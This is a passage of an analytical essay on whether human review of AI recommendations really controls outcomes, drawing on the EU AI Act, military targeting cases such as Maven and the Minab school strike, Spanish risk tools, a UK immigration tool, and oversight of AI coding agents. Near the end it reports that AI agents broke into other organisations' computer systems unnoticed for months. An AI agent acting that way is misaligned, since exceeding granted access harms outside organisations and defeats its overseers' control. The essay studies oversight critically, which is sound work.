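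There is a good argument that the Act demands more. Its first clause on human oversight requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and to test the system against preset metrics and thresholds. A hiring software company that relies on recruiters to catch unfair rejections cannot justify calling the remaining risk acceptable unless it knows how many they catch. This reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the Act does not name a detection rate or expressly require a trial with overseers. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, providers also assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

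### The standard and the delay

A technical standard could settle what counts as proof. Once the European Commission has published a reference to an official European standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. They had not finished it by November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late.

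The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and benefits now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a provider that says its system meets Article 14 is claiming voluntary compliance with a rule that has no agreed test.

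The extra time could be useful if the standards bodies spend it on how to test overseers. Their main choice is between checklists and empirical tests, which Langer, Lazar and Baum compare. A standard that requires only a list of features would be easy to apply to thousands of products, but it could give a legal presumption of effective oversight to systems whose reviewers catch almost nothing.

### What these procedures are good for

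Defenders of these procedures can point to changes that testing reviewers would not produce by itself. A developer who must provide a way to stop the system has to design one early, while that is still cheap. The Pentagon's first senior review takes place before formal development for the same reason. The rules also assign responsibility. If an American autonomous weapon lacks a way to break off an attack, an inquiry can ask three officials why they approved it. If a European employer puts an untrained clerk in charge of a hiring system, the employer has broken its own duty. This helps with tracing because it identifies people who were supposed to understand the system.

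Checking an interface reveals little about how people use it under pressure. An inspector can confirm that a button for rejecting recommendations exists and works, but the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were free to reject the suggested ratings and still often followed the bad ones. A completed review is therefore good evidence of the authority people have and of some of the information available to them, but weak evidence that they have enough time and skill. Unless the review included trials with people, an organisation that cites it as proof that humans make the decisions is claiming more than the review checked.

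### What a test of control would contain

Other fields already test people together with equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on medical devices advises manufacturers to test the final design with at least 15 people from each group of users, doing realistic tasks. A test of human control could likewise start with ordinary caseworkers or the crews who will deploy, rather than the developer's own experts.

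The pace of a test must match the planned use. If a command plans to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with ten reviewers always on duty and one reviewing each target, each reviewer has at most 14 minutes and 24 seconds per target on average. The test should allow no more time than that. It should also last a full shift and include missing data and a superior who wants a quick answer.

The test should include planted errors at a rate close to the real error rate. Armed forces can plant errors only in exercises, so testing before use is especially valuable to them. Refusals should go through the normal chain of command, and testers should compare the final decisions with those the software would have made alone.

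Testing an autonomous weapon requires a different task, since nobody approves each target. Operators could make predictions like those suggested earlier for the Harpy. Testers would then introduce something unexpected, such as a bus on a previously empty road, and measure how accurate the predictions were, how long operators took to notice the problem, and how often they stopped the attack in time.

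Whoever runs the test should set the pass mark before seeing any results, and should allow for chance. Suppose an agency wants to be 95% confident that its reviewers catch more than 80% of errors. A group that catches exactly 80% in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of catching 45 or more out of 50, so the pass mark should be 45, not 40. This assumes that the errors are independent, so the test needs many different errors and a fair number of reviewers. The test also needs a limit on false alarms.

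Such tests would be too expensive to repeat in full after every small software update. An agency could run a short version after minor changes and the full test after major changes or whenever it gives reviewers more cases or less time. Directive 3000.09 already requires new tests when software changes, but reviewers can also perform much worse when their caseload doubles and the software stays the same.

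## Records from military operations

Tests before use cannot show how reviewers behave in a war, when targets pile up and commanders want answers. Records of real operations could, but armed forces keep most of them secret. What outsiders know about how people used AI recommendations in recent wars comes from four kinds of evidence:

- Official record: a document or formal statement that the military issued.
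- Named testimony: an account from someone who speaks on the record and was in a position to know.
- Anonymous testimony: an account from people whom a journalist describes as involved but does not identify.
- Outside inference: a conclusion that people without access draw from strike counts, satellite images or local reports.

These grades describe how far outsiders can check a claim, not how likely it is to be true. An unnamed officer may be frank about a mistake that a military has reason to deny.

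### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Maven Smart System, which combined more than 150 data inputs, was used between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews.

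Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* paraphrases this statement alongside a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets. Cooper is a named source and the commander responsible, but his statement, like Hegseth's claim, covers only who had authority.

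Less is publicly known about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, wrote in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that Maven used Claude and that the military was using Maven to assist targeting in Iran. That does not show what Claude contributed to any particular target.

The best evidence on the pace of targeting comes from anonymous people involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The figure covers drawing up the lists and assessing how targets fit the operation's aims, but not the time lawyers or commanders then spent on each target.

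### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

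At the time of the deadly strike on a school in Iran, the American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

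The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, unless the military's images were older or less clear than reported.

Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though why they expected this is unclear. If so, these staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an error of omission, which the experiments described earlier did not measure.

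Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as specified while its users rely on it for something else. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The addition suggests that the check was feasible, but not that anyone had previously agreed Maven would do it.

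| Claim about Minab | Who supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN investigators; unnamed US officials | Outside inference and anonymous testimony |
| The site looked like a school years before | Analyses of commercial satellite images | Outside inference that others can check |
| The target database was out of date | Unnamed officials | Anonymous testimony |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the inquiry | Anonymous testimony |
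| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry | Anonymous testimony |
| Humans kept the final authority in the campaign | Cooper | Named testimony |

No published American finding supports any of these claims, and by September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

The error about the school was in the database before Maven processed it, and staff compiling a list by hand from it could have chosen the same building. Nobody has shown that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building.

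AI may still have contributed, either by leaving people less time to notice the error or by giving them false reassurance. The building had passed several reviews in years when the United States was not preparing an attack on this scale, which weakens the case for lost time. A slower process would have helped only if it had led someone to look at a recent image or find the analyst's note. False reassurance fits the officials' account better, but it depends on what the people who approved the target believed at the time, and no statements from them are public.

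Staff cuts are another possible explanation. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews, which included mapping the civilians around a target, were not mandatory but had become routine. Officials could not say whether a review would have prompted questions about the school.

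A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day were indiscriminate attacks and therefore war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, but its finding on verification counts against the claim that people exercised adequate judgment, regardless of how much the software contributed.

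The Pentagon's inquiry probably contains much better evidence. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led it and submitted his findings in April. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that by early July leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence assessment that usually follows a notable strike. Three unnamed sources called this a serious omission. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the assessment and needed more time because the failures went back years.

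The inquiry had not been published by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but he was not part of the operation and was giving an opinion. Even if a human did make the decision, that would not show the human was in control if the decision was based on a false record.

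### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known evidence on how long people spend reviewing AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

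According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army then allowed staff to act on Lavender's output without examining the reasons behind it. The main remaining check was whether the target was a man. Twenty seconds might have been plenty for this check. It could catch a woman listed in error, but it would have missed most of the errors that mattered, such as the listing of a male civilian who had a militant's old telephone.

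The Israeli military rejected the six officers' account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement is an official record, but its claim about analysts describes what the rules required rather than what officers did under pressure. Six officers who agree are stronger evidence than one, although readers cannot tell how typical they were or which units they served in. Target files showing the times and contents of each check would settle the disagreement, but the public has not seen any.

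Later reporting has covered the scale of AI use more than the human checks on it. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. In March 2026 Airwars was still quoting the officer who described the 20-second check. It also reported that Israel had never officially accepted that it had killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

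### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of results rather than review procedures. The Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), argues that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven then supplied computer vision software, which detects objects such as people and vehicles in drone footage.

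The method was a simple comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
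| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. With so few strikes in the earlier period, a difference of that size would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

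The counts are uncertain too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the later period spans a change in who collected the data. That page also estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, whereas the study's two periods alone add up to at least 104 deaths. The study presumably includes less certain reports or uses revised data.

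The US military's figures were far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The official record thus shows almost no civilian harm before or after Maven arrived. That count is implausibly low, since Africa Command tracked reports in internal documents of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone, so it does not prove that Maven was safe.

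### Why the increase cannot be attributed to Maven

Maven could have increased civilian deaths by making individual strikes less accurate, or by finding more targets and so leading to more strikes. The second is consistent with the programme's aim of speeding up targeting, and could have happened even if the software made no mistakes.

The number of strikes in Somalia rose before the Maven software arrived. In early 2017 President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The surge began in April, so this is about 3.8 strikes a month. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, there were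 47, or 3.9 a month. By this count, the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived.

The strike rate jumped in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Maven may have contributed, because users can take a year to learn to exploit a new system, but strike counts alone cannot distinguish its effect from that of changes in tactics or in the conflict. The government also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Either change could have affected who died, with or without AI.

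Bot Mutiny also cites figures from Manson's book for the accuracy of the first Maven models, which correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects, and sometimes fewer than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. The figures justify concern about the early software, but they may not apply to Somalia, where the military had collected the footage used to train the first models.

The study found no sign in Somalia that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, which undermines the claim that it did. The study does not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous either, and Shabibi accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A fair comparison would need strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

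### Two strikes in Syria and Iraq

A single well-documented strike could reveal more about human control than a comparison of death tolls. The closest public example is a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

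If this account is accurate, the AI output influenced the strike and correctly detected a vehicle. The important question is how anyone concluded that the vehicle's occupants were a threat. The public account leaves out what else the commander saw and how long he had to consider it, so readers cannot tell whether he judged the danger independently or treated the detection as sufficient.

Even less is on record about the strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on the night of 2 February 2024. American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

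Airwars combined the two statements and suggested that this might be the first time a military had acknowledged a civilian death in an AI-assisted strike. This is Airwars's inference, because Moore did not say that AI had helped find every target. When Airwars asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes Moore had described.

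The second answer greatly weakens the first, because investigators who cannot find out whether AI was involved would see no indication of it even if it had been. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none explored the technology used to select the target. The assessments were meant to decide whether civilians had been harmed.

Recording whether a strike used AI would take little effort. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, already puts a standard notice on intelligence products generated with AI. The Pentagon's system for tracking civilian harm, which its Inspector General reviewed in May 2026, would be a natural place to record this information. Without it, even a thorough casualty count does not show which strikes used AI. The count is also incomplete. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report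 Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

### Strike rates and review seconds

Without logs, critics often rely on the speed of targeting. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the geospatial agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That is one every 3.6 seconds, but like Kurilla's thousand strikes a day, the figure describes a system's capacity, not the time people spend on each decision. It also includes targets that Maven dismissed.

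Review time for a single target is more informative, but only alongside a record of the earlier work. An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds may need only to check that nothing has changed if analysts spent the previous two days confirming the target from separate sources. If software produced the target that morning and nobody else examined it, the officer's 20 seconds are the only human review. The dispute over Lavender is largely about which of these descriptions is accurate.

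Minab shows that earlier human work on a target can also be falsely reassuring. The site had been in American files for years and had passed repeated reviews, so people may have spent considerable time on it in total. But an officer who studied the database entry for an hour before approving the strike would still have read that the site was a military facility, whereas someone who looked at a recent, sharp image for ten seconds might have seen the playground. An investigator therefore has to know what information each person checked the recommendation against and how old it was.

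### The log entries that would settle it

For each target, including those that people rejected, a useful log would contain:

- the AI systems and versions involved, and whether they found, identified, ranked or merely displayed the target;
- the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, with any confidence score or warning;
- the source and date of each piece of underlying intelligence, including the newest image;
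- the earlier human checks, with who made them, when, and what independent information they used;
- the reviewer's own assessment before seeing the recommendation, where the procedure allows for one;
- the time the reviewer opened and closed the file, which items they opened, and how many other targets were waiting;
- the decision, the reasons for it, and what happened after any refusal;
- a strike number linking the file to later findings about what the weapon hit and whom it harmed.

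The list includes rejected targets because a log of strikes alone would omit every error that reviewers caught. With records of both strikes and rejections, investigators could estimate the share of errors that reviewers caught, using a sample of targets whose true identity was later established.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep such logs secret, since an enemy could learn from them how to fool the software or its users. But they could still record the information and let an auditor with security clearance inspect it and publish totals, such as the share of targets that had an independent check or an image less than a month old. Much of this information already passes through the targeting software, so recording it should add little work for staff during an operation.

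A log cannot show what a reviewer understood. If one officer opens a current image and fails to notice a playground in it, and another studies the image carefully but makes an honest mistake, their records would look the same. Interviews soon after a strike can help investigators distinguish the two cases, provided they have a record to compare the answers with.

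## Records from public agencies

Civilian agencies are easier to observe than armed forces. Auditors, journalists and people using freedom of information laws have obtained some records of how officials treat AI recommendations, including the override rate for one Spanish police system. These records seldom show how often the recommendations were right, which outsiders also need to know.

Even rough values for both figures would be useful. Reviewers have to override the tool to correct an error, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If officials change 5% of recommendations and the tool is wrong 20% of the time, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, they might catch all of its errors or hardly any, as the second reviewer did in the benefits office example.

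### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a risk level from negligible to extreme. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly, while at the highest they protect her around the clock. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports that police had made more than eight million assessments by January 2026 and were following over 100,000 active cases.

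Fernando Miró directs the university research centre helping to recalibrate VioGén. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), he said the ministry had always insisted that an algorithm cannot decide alone, and that professionals take the decisions.

Officers can raise the VioGén risk score by hand if they see a greater risk. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Ten years later, officials gave a figure of about 95% to the New York Times, whose investigation was republished by The Star in Malaysia as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The later figure may be a new measurement or a repeat of the old one. The ministry announced the move to VioGén 2 in January 2025, and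 no separate override rate for the new version appears to be public.

An override rate of 5% over eight million assessments would mean about 400,000 changed scores. If the figure is roughly right, officers have the authority to disagree with the tool and sometimes use it. But people draw opposite conclusions from the 95% of scores left unchanged. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal likewise argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and its counterpart in Catalan prisons to disregard their own judgment. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told the Australian broadcaster ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and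 that it reduces the bias in their subjective judgments.

The override rate cannot settle this disagreement. Experienced officers may trust the tool because they have seen it get cases right, or because years of accepting its scores have made them less attentive. If López Ossorio is right about bias, more overrides could make the assessments worse.

The rate also leaves out some of the officers' influence. Officers choose how to answer the questionnaire, so one who thinks a woman is in danger can record a doubtful answer in a way that raises her score, without overriding anything. Officers can also open a case when the victim has not filed a complaint, and El País reports that such cases make up 25% to 30% of new ones.

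### How often VioGén is right

The Interior Ministry has published some outcomes. According to The Star, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The rate rises with the risk level, as it should, but 8% is high for a level called negligible. By 2024, at least 247 women had been killed after an assessment. Judges reviewed 98 of these killings, and the New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of those 98 women at negligible or low risk.

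Those 55 deaths are strong evidence that a low score does not guarantee safety, but they do not give an error rate. If 80% of all women assessed had scores of negligible or low, the other 20% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and their risk of being killed would be about three times as high. The software would be separating more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones while still missing more than half of the killings. Police protection complicates the comparison further, because it may be the only reason a woman with a high score was unharmed.

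A single killing is similarly limited as evidence. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026) reports that a 33-year-old woman killed in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, in January 2026 had been rated "low risk". To judge the review, an investigator would need to know whether the officer had information that should have raised the score.

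Researchers could check this across many cases by examining old files that mention strangulation. López Ossorio told El País that attempted strangulation is the main indicator of lethal violence where there has been physical violence. Yet in January 2026 the ministry was still planning to add it to the risk indicators, along with digital violence, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill children. If officers raised the scores in these files more often than in otherwise similar ones, they were using relevant information to which the software gave too little weight or none. If not, the case for automation bias would be much stronger than the 95% figure makes it.

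The revision is taking longer than planned. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry was still preparing the new protocol in December, after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to introduce it.

The women could catch some errors, since they often know things about the man that the police do not. But only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their score, so most could not dispute it. Eticas carried out the audit through reverse engineering and interviews. It had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards, and says the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it.

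### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether an inmate will commit another violent offence after release. Prison and justice professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the "great majority" of cases. This is weaker evidence than the VioGén figure because it does not include a percentage or period.

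Outsiders know more about RisCanvi than about its reviewers, although audits of the tool disagree. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* compared RisCanvi with public data on inmates and reoffending and concluded that it does not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop RisCanvi, objected that Eticas relied on the situation in 2015 and that the algorithm has changed substantially since. From 2016 it distinguished between kinds of violence, which he believes has reduced the number of inmates wrongly classed as likely reoffenders. Euronews (2024) reports his reply and an audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, which had access to official data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases".

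Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that two academics have since found mismatches between some of the system's predictions and violent incidents in prison. They recommend revising the cut-off point and what counts as a risk factor. The Catalan justice department told the newspaper that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity".

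Dribia's access to official data makes its finding on bias hard to dismiss, and Andrés Pueyo's objection weakens the Eticas results as evidence about the current version of RisCanvi. But predictive capacity and bias are properties of the tool, and these findings do not show whether professionals notice when it is wrong. It will be wrong about many inmates even if it predicts as well as similar instruments abroad. Eticas reports that people who work with the system, such as lawyers and psychologists, often do not fully understand how it works, which is a reason to doubt that they notice its errors.

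Comparing people's predictions with and without the score would be more informative. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, but a study with volunteers cannot supply the missing figures for everyday prison work.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

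The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to immigration records and returns a ranked list of cases, each with a suggested next action. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Campaigners obtained training materials and other documents about the tool. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that the tool's design pushes officials towards accepting its output, because they must explain their decision only when they reject it. The group says the training materials cover deportations, conditions of immigration bail and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

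The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, ruled on how much of this material the Home Office had to release. Its *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's position at length. The Home Office says staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that a person reviews every recommendation before any decision that would affect an irregular migrant. It says accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system. It also says IPIC only suggests which cases to work on and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

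The extra step after acceptance is a real safeguard because it gives officials a second chance to stop. The two accounts of the tool's scope may also be compatible. Privacy International (2025) lists rules on digital reporting and bail conditions. Such rules could flag a person's conditions for an official to review without proposing what those conditions should be.

The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description and allowed it to withhold the remaining passages. He was deciding whether releasing them would harm immigration control, so his ruling does not establish how carefully staff review recommendations. In August 2025, Privacy International filed a broader challenge with the same regulator, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which Computer Weekly describes as a 94-page legal submission. No decision on it appears to be public.

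The Home Office could probably calculate an override rate easily, since officials mark each recommendation as accepted or rejected, but the ruling does not include one. The Home Office also checks a random sample from its data and rules every year. Those checks could show how often the recommendations are suitable, but it has not disclosed the results. Until it publishes such figures, its claim only describes a procedure, and outsiders cannot tell how often staff reject recommendations.

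Even a high rejection rate would reflect only part of the tool's influence. A caseworker can reject a case on the list but may never see one that the rules left out or ranked near the bottom. To find such mistakes, someone has to review cases the tool did not recommend.

### How the work affects the rate

Privacy International identified a pressure on caseworkers to accept recommendations, because disagreeing requires extra paperwork. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day, doubts 12 of them, and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting those 12 would take an hour longer than accepting them. But the Home Office has a good reason to ask for explanations, because they can reveal a faulty rule that is producing bad recommendations for everyone. It could keep this benefit and reduce the pressure by also requiring a short explanation for a random sample of acceptances.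 If the rejection rate then rose, the old form had probably discouraged staff from rejecting recommendations.

The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances and rejections, but a target for the number of cases closed each day would also favour whichever response is quicker.

Fear of blame may push reviewers to change scores in one direction only. If a prison psychologist overrides a high RisCanvi score and the released inmate attacks someone, the override is on file under the psychologist's name. If the psychologist accepts a high score for a harmless inmate who then stays in prison, nobody is likely to discover the mistake. Staff could therefore override many low scores and almost no high ones. A single override rate would conceal this, so agencies need to count upward and downward changes separately. The incentives are less clear with VioGén. An officer who raises a score commits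 colleagues to more protection work, but one who leaves it low may have to explain a death, even if the software is also blamed.

Only a record of police officers' judgments before they saw the software's score can show how often it changed their minds. Suppose officers kept the software's rating of a woman's risk in 95% of cases. If their own earlier ratings had agreed with it in 80% of cases, the software would have changed their minds in 15 of every 20 disagreements. If their earlier ratings had agreed with it in 95% of cases, it might have changed nothing.

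Later reviewers usually have the score when they start. Spanish judges can use VioGén results when they consider restraining orders. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that more than 200 provincial court decisions in 2024 cited an older prison formula, a table of ten risk factors from 1993, as a compelling reason to grant or deny temporary release. When a prison professional and a judge have both seen a score and agree with it, their agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would.

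### What an agency would have to publish

To show that review corrects errors, an agency could have independent experts recheck a random sample of overrides and another of acceptances, without telling them what the software recommended. Suppose officials handle 100,000 yes-or-no recommendations a year and override 5,000, and the experts find that 70% of the overrides were right and 2% of the acceptances were wrong. This would mean that officials corrected about 3,500 of the software's 5,400 errors, or 65%, and missed the other 1,900. They also introduced about 1,500 errors, so their review reduced the number of wrong decisions from about 5,400 to 3,400.

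Most of the checking should go into the acceptances. If the 2% came from 4 errors in a sample of 200, the number of missed errors could be from about 500 to 4,800, and the detection rate from 42% to 87%. A sample of 2,000 with 40 errors would narrow the detection rate to between 58% and 72%, ignoring uncertainty about the overrides.

Risk scores need a different check, because a prediction of low risk can be correct even if harm follows. The agency would have to publish how often harm followed at each risk level, for both the software's original scores and the final scores, and what protection or supervision each group received.

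| Other information to publish | What outsiders could judge from it |
|---|---|
| Acceptances and overrides each year, by version of the tool and direction of change | Whether the rate is current, and whether staff disagree in only one direction |
| Caseload and review time | Whether staff could have read the files |
| The steps, forms and targets attached to accepting and to rejecting | Whether accepting is the easier choice |
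| What happened after each override | Whether disagreement changes the outcome |
| A sample of cases that the tool did not recommend | Whether it overlooks cases that no reviewer sees |

The Home Office argues that migrants could use details of its criteria to make their cases look unimportant. That may justify withholding the rules, but a yearly total of acceptances and rejections would not reveal them. Agencies can be reluctant to release even totals. Spain's Interior Ministry told journalists that police had stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. The ministry refused to say how many cases the tool, which was designed to detect false crime reports, processed each year or what share it judged false, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025).

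## Records from companies that run AI agents

AI companies can record human oversight in more detail than most public agencies can, because their software can log every step an AI agent takes and every time a person intervenes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this data. They also disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, in some cases months before anyone noticed.

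Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot without tools can only suggest how to fix a program, while a coding agent can open the files, change them, run a test, read the error and try again, perhaps dozens of times, before it reports back.

A person could approve each of these steps, which would put a human in the loop. But the agent would then stop whenever its user was away, and the user would have to read many requests, most of them harmless. Many users therefore move to supervising the agent, which puts a human on the loop.

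Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if the researchers had spent all their time watching the agents, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention.

### Approving each step

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic warns in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users accept 97% of the requests. As with VioGén, this figure alone does not show how carefully people check.

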